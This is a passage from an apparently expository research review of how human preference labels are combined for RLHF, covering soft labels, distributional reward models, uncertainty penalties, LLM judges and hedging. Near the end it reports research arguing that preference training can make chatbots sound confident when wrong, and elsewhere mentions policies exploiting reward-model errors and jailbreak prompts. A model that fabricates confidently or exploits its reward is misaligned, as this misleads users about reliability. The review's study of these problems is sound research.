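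Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that developers should preserve it. However, a rounded average worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it is a single label with no record of disagreement. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the gain comes from using all the ratings and their order. If three people answer "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "agree", the average is close to "neutral", while taking the most common rating means picking one of the three at random. With about three raters and five options, such ties must have happened often, which may be why the most common rating did barely better than a single rater's. The experiment is therefore good evidence against ignoring ratings, but weaker evidence against majority vote on forms with two options, where three votes always produce a winner.

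The toxicity scores also came from one LLM judge. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the judge 85% of the time on average, so the scores are a reasonable measure of toxicity. But they don't measure whether a trained model reflects the participants' range of views, which is the usual reason for preserving disagreement.

The rules had no consistent effect on other abilities. After training on unanimous labels, the largest model lost 5.5 percentage points on a general-knowledge test, while the smallest gained 1.3.

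Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales, this time keeping every rater's label. They converted the five-point ratings to three points (disagree, neutral, agree) and to two, which left out the neutral ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Removing the neutral ratings thus shrank the reduction more (by 0.027) than merging the strong and mild ones did (by 0.017), although the difference between three points and two was only marginally significant.

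The two-point models also had less training data, because their data left out every neutral rating. The experiment therefore can't show whether neutral ratings helped by marking some responses as in the middle or only by adding examples. Nobody rated the responses on a two-point form, so the experiment also doesn't show how people would have answered if forced to take a side.

In another test, the researchers gave each rating a numerical reward, with a neutral rating worth 0.5, and trained the models by reinforcement learning. With ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness, this method lowered toxicity by only 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO. The researchers didn't try other values for neutral ratings, so the choice of 0.5 may not be the cause of the weak result.

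### Soft labels in text classification

Researchers have tested soft labels more often on classifiers, which sort single texts into categories, than on reward models. The results from 2026 are mixed.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect judged whether it was sexist, and all three agreed on 66% of the comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, or on each annotator's labels separately.

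All three methods matched the majority label about equally well. Soft labels brought the models' predictions slightly closer to the actual vote shares, reducing the average gap from 25.4 to 24.3 percentage points when the models trained on one dialect at a time. Soft labels moved predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but further from them on unanimous comments in six of the eight.

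The models trained on soft labels became less confident in general, without learning much about which comments divide people. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, they were more uncertain about the contested one 60% to 66% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a simple word-frequency model scored 59% to 60%. If a reward model behaved the same way, its margins would shrink on clear pairs as well as contested ones.

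Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used about 20,000 posts, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Overall accuracy was 69.1% with both soft labels and majority labels. On posts where the raters split between "hateful" and "offensive", accuracy was 60.5% with soft labels and 59.5% with majority labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

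Soft labels did reduce overconfidence. When the models got one of these split posts wrong, their average confidence was 0.71 after training on majority labels and 0.65 after training on soft labels. A model with a separate output for each rater averaged 0.50, but was less accurate on posts that raters disagreed about.

In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had annotators look for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, in 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19. In preliminary experiments, soft labels led to better detection than majority labels, with the largest improvements on tweets that annotators found hardest to agree on.

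Tests like these can underrate soft labels when they count the majority label as the correct answer. If raters split two to one on a post, a model that gives the majority label a probability of two thirds gets no more credit than one that gives it 99%. When the measure rewards probabilities that match the split among raters, soft labels tend to do better, though not on every item.

None of these systems is a reward model, and Muhumuza and colleagues present the link to RLHF as a hypothesis to test. Unlike a classifier's probabilities, which are usually the final output, a reward model's margins are then used to train a policy.

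### What combining labels is for

People who argue about these rules often want different things from the combined label. Some want the best guess at a correct answer, some want an estimate of what a population wants, and others want the decision of a group with the right to make it.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. Under "extension", they apply the developers' own standards to cases the developers have no time to judge. Under "evidence", they provide information about a fact or what a community thinks. Under "authority", their judgment counts because they represent the people the system will affect.

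#### Removing error

The case for majority vote is strong when a question has a correct answer. If three raters are each right 77% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 87% of the time, rising to 92% with five raters. The argument goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, and Coyne accepts it as a possible defence of single-winner labels on factual questions.

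In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), 18 trained annotators checked whether a source text supported each sentence of an AI-written answer. Individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been 92% or higher, so the annotators probably shared some errors, which voting cannot remove.

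The project therefore collected more labels for difficult sentences. Two annotators labeled each sentence, and two more joined if they disagreed. If fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two voted. For later batches, the researchers used the Dawid–Skene estimates to remove the weakest annotators, then took a majority vote among three of the rest.

They also measured the harm from bad labels by training a hallucination detector on deliberately damaged data. When they replaced 15% of the final labels with labels that had been outvoted, the detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed hallucinations and false alarms, fell from 0.663 to 0.632. The minority votes here were mostly mistakes, and training on them made the detector modestly worse.

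Condorcet's argument also implies that one competent specialist is sometimes more useful than a hundred confident laypeople. If raters are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more raters lowers the accuracy further. This can happen when they judge a proof with a subtle error or a popular medical myth.

Single labels also suit extension, where labelers apply a standard that someone else has set. Lightman and colleagues tested new labelers against the researchers' own judgments of mathematical steps, which makes sense if the labelers were supposed to apply the researchers' standard. Similarly, if two labelers disagree about what a company's policy allows its chatbot to discuss, the company can say what it meant, so a vote is unnecessary.

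#### Checking whether disagreement is error

Before removing disagreement as error, a developer can test how much of it is error, most simply by asking the same people to label the same items again. Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 comments in later sessions, and annotators gave the same label 93.4% of the time on average. If random slips were the only source of disagreement, that consistency would imply an error rate of about 3.4%, and all three annotators would have agreed on about 90% of comments. They agreed on only 66%, so slips probably account for less than a third of the disagreement, even if some annotators remembered their earlier answers.

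Raters can also mark what they based their judgment on. In the data that Muhumuza and colleagues used, crowdworkers highlighted the words behind each label. In 58% of the cases where two raters split between "hateful" and "offensive", more than half of the words that either had highlighted appeared in both selections. These raters had noticed much the same words but set different thresholds for "hateful". Careless reading is therefore an unlikely explanation, but one of the two may still have misunderstood the definitions.

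#### Estimating what people want

If the developer wants to know what a community thinks, vote shares are the natural label because they record how opinion is divided. Coyne points out that high agreement between raters doesn't indicate quality in this case, because a representative group should disagree as much as the population does. Who the raters are matters more than how consistent they are, since five employees with the same taste can agree closely and still misrepresent the community's views.

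Chua and colleagues argue that even an accurate count can mislead if the label records only one winner. In their Malaysian study, people could accept any of three replies, and the winner was the reply that the most people accepted. Reply A won on 57 of the 107 prompts, reply B on 36 and reply C on 14. Yet a majority accepted each reply almost equally often, on 79 prompts for A, 80 for B and 73 for C.

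Much of A's lead may come from how ties were broken. With three people per prompt, replies often have the same number of acceptances. If participants had accepted replies at random, at their actual overall rate of 65%, and every tie had gone to the first reply in the list, A would have won about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19, which is close to the actual result. Labeling a single winner per prompt can thus make an arbitrary tie-breaking rule look like a consistent preference.

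The same calculation weakens another of their conclusions. They attribute the 79% of prompts with several majority-approved replies to valid cultural, regional or historical perspectives, but random acceptance at the same rate would produce about 80%. The participants' written explanations are better evidence for such perspectives than the percentage is. Either way, a hard label that rejects a widely accepted reply trains the reward model to score down a reply that most participants accepted.

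#### Deciding whose judgment counts

When people want incompatible things, a system still needs a rule for turning their vote shares into a decision. One option is majority rule, which can be defended without assuming that the majority is right. People commonly accept it as a fair way to end a disagreement, especially if those who lose one vote can expect to win others. Coyne notes that this defence is weaker when a minority loses repeatedly, and that giving some groups extra weight may then be justified.

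Under the authority model, a single crowdworker has no special standing. Coyne argues that a group of raters can gain it if the group is randomly chosen or representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its answers. One objection is that developers still choose the questions and the voting rule. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them to decide. The comparison works only if the developer doesn't interfere in the raters' decisions, because a company that can discard the results whenever it likes is only surveying opinion.

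Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat labeling as a collective decision in which the people affected by a system have a stake. These people rarely label the training data, but they may care which labels the developer uses, where the labels come from and how far to trust them. The researchers want the weight of each group to be decided democratically, for instance by a council with expert advisers. This would be slow and expensive for routine labels, but is more realistic for choosing a rule once and applying it to many pairs.

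The choice of raters affects the trained model. Among Ali and colleagues' participants, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating to the same kind of material. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. This difference is less than half the gap between keeping every rating and using only the most common one, so even with a balanced group of raters, the way a developer combines their ratings can affect the model more than the raters' gender does.

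A single comparison often mixes several of these purposes. A rater who picks the better of two medical answers may be judging accuracy, tone and compliance with a policy. Coyne recommends asking about such qualities separately and choosing the raters and the rule for each. A developer could have doctors check the facts, use vote shares from patients for the tone, and let the people who wrote the policy settle questions about it.

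Ali and colleagues' results offer some support for keeping qualities separate. Of the responses that participants found emotionally aware, they also rated 21% as toxic. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but adding ratings of emotional awareness cut the reduction to 0.159. Emotional awareness improved by 0.084, no more than when the researchers trained on it alone. When combining the ratings, the researchers applied the same loss to both kinds of pair and did not mark which quality the raters had judged.

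## How reward models score pairs that divide raters

A rule for combining labels sets the targets for the training data. But developers mostly use reward models on outputs that nobody has rated, so the model has to predict people's judgments from the text alone. A standard reward model can indicate expected disagreement about a pair only by giving both outputs similar rewards, and it usually fails to do so. To address this, researchers have built reward models that predict a range of rewards for each output instead of one number.

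### Contested pairs in two datasets

Most of the evidence on human disagreement comes from Zhang and colleagues. The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets originally included only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues released each rater's individual answers, with support from the datasets' creators.

Four people judged each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs. They could call a tie or say that one reply was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters gave each reply its own score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, treating a one-point difference as slight and a larger one as significant.

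A pair counted as contested if raters preferred opposite replies, unless every preference was slight. A pair is therefore not contested if two raters slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B. The figures given earlier, 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2, use this definition. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who used it trained on few of the pairs that divide people most.

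To find out why raters split, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then labeled another 50 pairs from each, with moderate agreement. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
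| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Doubts about the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset, so many pairs had more than one cause of disagreement. In one underspecified request, a user asked a model to pretend to be a database server. One reply described the server in prose and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are sensible readings of the request.

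The last row covers mistakes in the replies, such as invented facts, that some raters missed or minded less than others. Even if rater oversight caused all of these splits, it would explain only 14% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. This supports the conclusion that most disagreement is not rater error. But the researchers inferred the causes from the replies and did not ask the raters. Almost any two replies differ in length or format, so a split caused by a careless click can be mistaken for a difference in taste.

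### The margins of standard reward models

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, one version on majority labels and another on every rater's label. For HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which directly predict a reply's score from 1 to 5. They tested these models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also tested a larger public reward model, Skywork 27B, on MultiPref.

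For the Bradley–Terry models, they measured the probability given to whichever reply had the higher reward. This is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and can't be lower. The averages on uncontested pairs were:

| Reward model | Raters agreed on a winner | Most raters called a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Majority labels, MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Every label, MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
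| Majority labels, HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Every label, HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Ties should score close to 0.5, but Skywork favored one reply in a tie almost as strongly as it favored a clear winner. Training on every label lowered the figures in both columns, so it made the models less confident in general.

The models favored one reply about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed pairs, even after training on every label. For example, the regression model trained on combined scores put the replies 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, 1.22 on contested pairs, 1.34 on the most strongly contested pairs, and 0.86 on ties.

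The researchers also tested whether a narrow margin could identify contested pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more likely to be contested than a randomly chosen uncontested pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so a narrow margin did not indicate disagreement.

The causes of disagreement suggest a reason for this. If raters on average slightly prefer longer replies, a reward model learns to reward length. It then gives wide margins to pairs that differ greatly in length, which are also the pairs most likely to divide raters who want detail from those who don't.

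Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on such rewards, but they infer that it would learn one side of a contested question as firmly as it would learn an answer everyone prefers.

### What one reward learns from different groups

The idea of predicting a distribution of rewards grew out of a theoretical problem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a single reward means when raters' answers depend on what they call hidden context, which is anything the reward model can't observe, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

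Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers a reply's benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80% of the votes go to the reply that leaves the grant out, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes scores that reply log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher. This happens because the votes record which reply each person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them.

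With more than two replies, the ranking can also depend on which other replies are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank replies by their Borda count, which is each reply's average share of the vote against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A wins 60% of the vote against each of the others, for a Borda count of 0.60. Reply B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a Borda count of 0.70. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B and A would come first if C were not in the data.

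Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% falsely rank C above B, B's count falls to 0.40 and A wins.

The problem disappears if people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every reply, such as a normal distribution with the same spread, because the rewards then rank replies by their average benefit. But in general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. The average is also not always the right target, because it gives people with extreme preferences more influence, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

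DPO skips the reward model but still has the same problem. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) that DPO and methods that train a reward model both often assume all raters have the same preferences.

### Predicting a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each output a distribution of rewards. In their mean-and-variance model, the reward of output A follows a normal distribution with mean μ(A) and standard deviation s(A), which is its spread. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

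P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A second version, the categorical model, assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels.

They tested both on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons asked for the more helpful reply and half for the less harmful one. The mean-and-variance model attributed 11% of the variation in rewards to hidden context when trained only on helpfulness comparisons, 23% when trained only on harmlessness comparisons, and 47% when trained on both. The higher share showed that the data mixed two standards, although nothing in the model's input identified them.

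On MultiPref, the same kind of model picked the reply that raters preferred only 53% of the time. Its loss ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike, so Zhang and colleagues changed it to predict every answer a rater could give. In their version, the difference between the two rewards follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ s(A) s(B).

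A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means the rater calls a tie. From 0.5 to 1.5, the rater slightly prefers A, and above 1.5, the rater significantly prefers A. The same cut-offs with a minus sign apply to B. The correlation ρ accounts for raters who like or dislike both replies, and the researchers set it in proportion to the share of ties on the pair. Training then brings the predicted share of raters giving each judgment close to the actual share.

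Suppose the means differ by 1, both standard deviations are 0.5 and the rewards are uncorrelated. The difference has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. The model predicts that 22% of raters will call a tie, 52% will slightly prefer A, 24% will significantly prefer A and 2% will prefer B.

The standard deviation is most useful when the means are equal, because it can separate indifferent raters from evenly divided ones, which a Bradley–Terry margin cannot. If the standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts 92% ties. If they are 2, it predicts only 14% ties, with 30% of raters significantly preferring each response.

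To flag contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues looked for a small difference in means combined with large spreads. For HelpSteer2 they also trained a five-class model, which predicts how many raters will give a reply each score from 1 to 5, and flagged replies likely to get the extreme scores. In the table below, accuracy is how often a model picked the reply that a rater preferred, and detection is the AUROC for contested pairs:

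| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five classes | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

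The revised model matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy and detected contested pairs better than chance, but its detection scores were modest. Each score has a standard error of about 0.04, because only about 55 to 75 of each 500 test pairs would be strongly contested.

A rough calculation, assuming the detector's scores are roughly normally distributed, shows what 0.615 means in practice. If a developer used the detector to discard the most suspicious tenth of MultiPref, about one in five of the discarded pairs would be strongly contested, compared with one in nine across the dataset. More than 80% of the strongly contested pairs would remain in the dataset.

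### Why the spread is hard to learn

Labels that name only a winner contain little information about spread. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted votes unchanged. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5 predict that 92% of raters will prefer A, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 5. Many datasets also have only two replies per prompt, so one vote share has to determine two means and two standard deviations. The fixed cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues use for ties and strong preferences help because they set a scale.

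Fang and colleagues instead give each reply a rough quality label of bad, normal or good. The borders between these labels are two fixed points on the reward scale. Suppose the borders are at −1 and 1, and a reply's reward has an 84% chance of exceeding −1 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1. Its mean is then 1, and −1 is one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2.

For models trained on MultiPref, the added labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on which reward model or LLM judge supplied them. On PPE-P, another test, two of the three new models scored 56.3% and 58.2%, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels scored 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from the extra information in the quality labels, which the other models didn't get. Each label came from a single score, so the fitted spread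 could reflect how hard that score is to predict more than how much people disagree.

A normal distribution may also be the wrong shape for the ratings. If half the raters give a reply 1 out of 5 and half give it 5, the matching normal distribution has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. It puts 38% of raters between 2 and 4, where there are none. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that such splits are common. In HelpSteer2's individual helpfulness ratings, 28% of cases had separate clusters of scores, and 24% had both low and high scores. On MultiPref, by contrast, raters fully agreed about harmlessness in 87% of cases.

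Wang and colleagues propose a reward model that assumes no particular shape for the distribution of rewards. It starts from random noise and, guided by the prompt and reply, removes the noise in ten steps until a reward remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible rewards, which can form several clusters.

On average, these rewards were closer to the human helpfulness ratings than a prediction that ignored the reply. They formed separate clusters for 63% of the replies that received both low and high human scores, but also for 38% of the replies whose human scores differed by at most one point. Many of the clusters therefore don't correspond to a real division among raters.

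### Disagreement and ignorance

A wide spread in a reward model's predicted scores can mean that people disagree about an output or that the model was trained on too little relevant data to judge it. A model trained on thousands of gift recommendations may correctly predict that half of people will find a long one tiresome. The same model may be unable to tell whether a mathematical proof is right, even though every expert would agree on the answer. More training data should help with the proof but won't make people agree about the gift recommendation.

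Siththaranjan and colleagues want the spread in their predicted scores to represent only hidden context, so it should stay wide even with unlimited data. Other researchers use a spread to represent uncertainty that more data would reduce. The two are easy to confuse because both can appear as a standard deviation.

One way to separate them is to train several reward models that each predict a mean and a spread. The total variance then has two parts:

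total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means.

If three reward models all give a reply a mean score of 1 and a spread of 0.9, they all predict that raters will disagree. If they give means of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.9, each with a spread of 0.2, each model predicts that raters will agree, but the models predict different scores. This is an imperfect way to separate disagreement among raters from uncertainty in the models, because models trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

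Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested a single score against both sources of uncertainty. To imitate inconsistent labels, they swapped winner and loser in part of the training data. The score rose as the swapped share approached half, then fell as more of the labels agreed on the reversed preference. It was also higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary English chat.

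Both therefore affect the score, and a high value could come from either. Random swaps also imitate human disagreement poorly, because they affect all kinds of pairs alike, while real raters agree on some pairs and divide on others for reasons that may be visible in the text.

### What training can do with a spread

**Skipping or correcting pairs.** Zhang and colleagues suggest removing pairs that are likely to be contested, or handling them separately, during RLHF. They didn't measure how this would affect the trained policy. A weak detector would also leave most contested pairs in place.

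Setting aside a reward model's least certain judgments can also raise its accuracy on the rest. On one test of helpfulness, Wang and colleagues' model chose the right reply in 80.8% of pairs. After they removed the 30% of pairs where the two replies' reward distributions overlapped most, it was right on 88.1% of the remainder. An ordinary reward model, which gives each reply a single score, would probably also be more accurate if the pairs with the closest scores were removed, because the overlap depends partly on the difference between the distributions' means.

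*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrects suspicious labels during DPO without predicting a spread. It compares each pair's current margin with a running average. A margin well above average supports the label, one well below suggests that the label is reversed, and one near the average is weak evidence for a tie. Training then combines updates that strengthen the labeled preference, reverse it or shrink the margin.

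Policies trained this way had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, as judged by a reward model, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. This gain is little evidence of how well the method handles contested pairs, because it hardly distinguished them from unanimous ones. On MultiPref, the average weight on "tie" was 0.090 for contested pairs and 0.081 for unanimous ones. In a test on a smaller model, removing the tie option lowered the win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the option to reverse labels lowered it to 51.6%. Reversing a label makes sense if the rater made a mistake, but on a contested pair it may overwrite a minority's real preference.

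A developer can also subtract part of the spread from the mean as a penalty. If the penalty is half the spread, an output with a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2 scores 0.90. An output with a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.9 scores 0.75, so the output with the lower mean ranks higher.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a size for the penalty. They imagine an adversary who can make the rewards worse than predicted but pays a price for departing from the predicted distribution. For normally distributed rewards, the cautious score is

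μ − s²/(2β),

where β is the weight on the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. In the example above, the output with the smaller spread wins if β is below about 1.9, and the one with the higher mean wins if β is larger. When β is large, the policy can't move far to exploit a faulty reward, so caution matters less. The work is purely theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty is useful only if the spread tracks the reward model's ignorance.

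Lowering rewards that may be wrong makes sense because a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes. But when people disagree about an output, the reward may correctly summarize their views. Lowering it is then a choice to favor outputs that nobody minds over outputs that some people love and others dislike.

Disagreement can still be a useful warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, by the bottom 1% point of each reward distribution. This penalizes a wide spread, and for a normal distribution it means subtracting 2.33 standard deviations from the mean. Without this penalty, the harmful reply scored above the safe one for 30.5% of prompts with the mean-and-variance model and 32.1% with the categorical model. With it, these figures fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary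 reward model. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by two points for the mean-and-variance model and stayed the same for the categorical one. The penalty worked because a helpful but harmful reply meets one of the two standards in the data and violates the other, which gives it a wide spread. The researchers tested only the reward models, so any benefit to a trained chatbot is an inference.

In best-of-N sampling, the gains were small or were measured only by another model. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy with 32 candidates from 57.6% to 57.8% by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues found that scoring each reply by a lower point of its distribution led to better choices, as measured by a larger reward model.

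Some researchers trained policies, but not always with a penalty. Wang and colleagues used their model's mean reward, and their policy scored 74.8 on a chatbot test, against 73.6 with an ordinary reward model. This shows that the new model's average rewards were at least as useful as the ordinary model's, but not that predicting a spread helped. Fang and colleagues found that a plain mean-and-variance model and a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels both quickly led to worse replies during reinforcement learning, while their own version with quality labels remained stable. Predicting a spread therefore does not by itself prevent replies from getting worse.

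Sun and colleagues ran the clearest test of how an uncertainty penalty affects a policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and had an LLM judge compare its replies with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate rose from 14.6% to a peak of 49.1% after 640 steps, then declined. With the penalty, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. It reached 50.3% when they used the lowest reward from five separately trained models. A penalty five times as strong prevented stable learning.

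Sun and colleagues penalize each reply by the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other replies, which worked better than penalizing the standard deviation. However, this penalty can rank a bad reply above an ordinary one. Suppose all other replies have a mean reward of 0 and every standard deviation is 1. A reply with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1, while a bad reply with a mean of −3 has an overlap of only 0.32. With the weight of 10 used in the experiment, the ordinary reply scores −10 and the bad one −6.2. Rewards in practice vary more, which weakens the effect, but some of the improvement may come from favoring unusual rewards over uncertain ones. The experiment didn't examine whether the policy treated contested questions differently.

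A spread penalty can fail the worst-off group, which it seems designed to protect. Suppose nine in ten people value reply A at 1 and the tenth values it at 5. Its mean is 1.4 and its spread is 1.2, so with a penalty of half the spread it scores 0.8. Everyone values reply B at 0.9, so it has no spread and scores 0.9. B therefore scores higher, although everyone prefers A. This happens because the penalty lowers the score in the same way whether a minority benefits unusually or is harmed unusually.

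A developer who wants to protect a minority could instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group. This requires knowing or inferring which raters belong together, because the spread of rewards doesn't show which raters are worst off. It also requires a common scale for the groups' rewards, and the same comparisons can fit scales that lead to opposite choices. In the college example, if leaving out the Pell Grant counts as 0 for everyone, mentioning it puts high-income students at −1, so the rule favours leaving it out. If leaving it out instead counts as −20 for low-income students, because they may not learn how to afford college, and mentioning it brings them to 0, the rule favours mentioning it.

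*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as separate goals and aims for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. This avoids putting the groups' preferences on a common scale, but a policy that serves only the majority can also be Pareto-optimal, so someone still has to choose among the policies that qualify.

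### LLM judges on contested pairs

LLM judges also tend to name a winner when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues used the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot test, and counted how often the judge picked one reply:

| Human answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73% | 65% |
| Most raters called a tie | 43% | 52% |
| Contested | 74% | 57% |
| Strongly contested | 76% | 65% |

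These verdicts consistently favored certain kinds of reply, which does more harm than random verdicts would. On contested pairs from prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, when one reply complied and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both replies refused, in 77% of cases it preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help. A reply that simply said the model couldn't comply won only 22% of the time.

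The judge also gave lower scores to requests for clarification. When a prompt was underspecified, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while replies that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.9. Both are reasonable ways to handle an unclear request, but a developer who chose the second would get a lower score. Hedged answers may also lose points, since reward models tend to score uncertain wording lower.

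Zhang and colleagues then used their five-class model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. They ranked the prompts by the predicted chance that replies would get extreme scores and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying reply every time. In 8, the request was underspecified. A model asked for clarification in 6 cases and lost in 5 of them.

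These numbers are small, but they show that a detector too weak to filter data automatically can still help people find prompts worth reading. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. The tests would then stop penalising models that ask for clarification or refuse, but developers would need a separate test of whether their models do so at the right times.

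## How preference training affects hedging

A chatbot asked for the capital of Mauritania can reply "It's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott". Both replies name the right city, so a rater might well call them equal. A developer would want the second wording only from a model that is likely to be wrong. But if raters tend to pick the first, and a reward model learns this preference, training could make a policy sound certain whether or not it is right.

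DeVilling (2025) defends the strong version of this view in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF because raters penalise replies that admit uncertainty. The paper is philosophical and includes no new experiment. Whether its argument holds depends on what raters prefer, what reward models learn from those preferences, and how training changes the policy.

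### What raters prefer

In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four preference datasets, including the WebGPT comparisons. They call phrases like "I'm certain" strengtheners and phrases like "I'm not sure, maybe" weakeners. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When a text with a weakener was paired with a plain text, which had neither kind of phrase, raters chose the weakened text 9% less often. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

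Plain wording sounds confident to readers. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time, whether the answer opened with a strengthener or with plain wording such as "The answer is". After a weakener, about 90% chose to look the answer up.

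Raters may have had a good reason to dislike weakeners. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chatbots to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%. A rater who can't check the facts would therefore pick the better answer more often by avoiding the hedged one. If both answers are right, the direct one is shorter and easier to use. The counts from the preference datasets don't show how many of the rejected texts were wrong.

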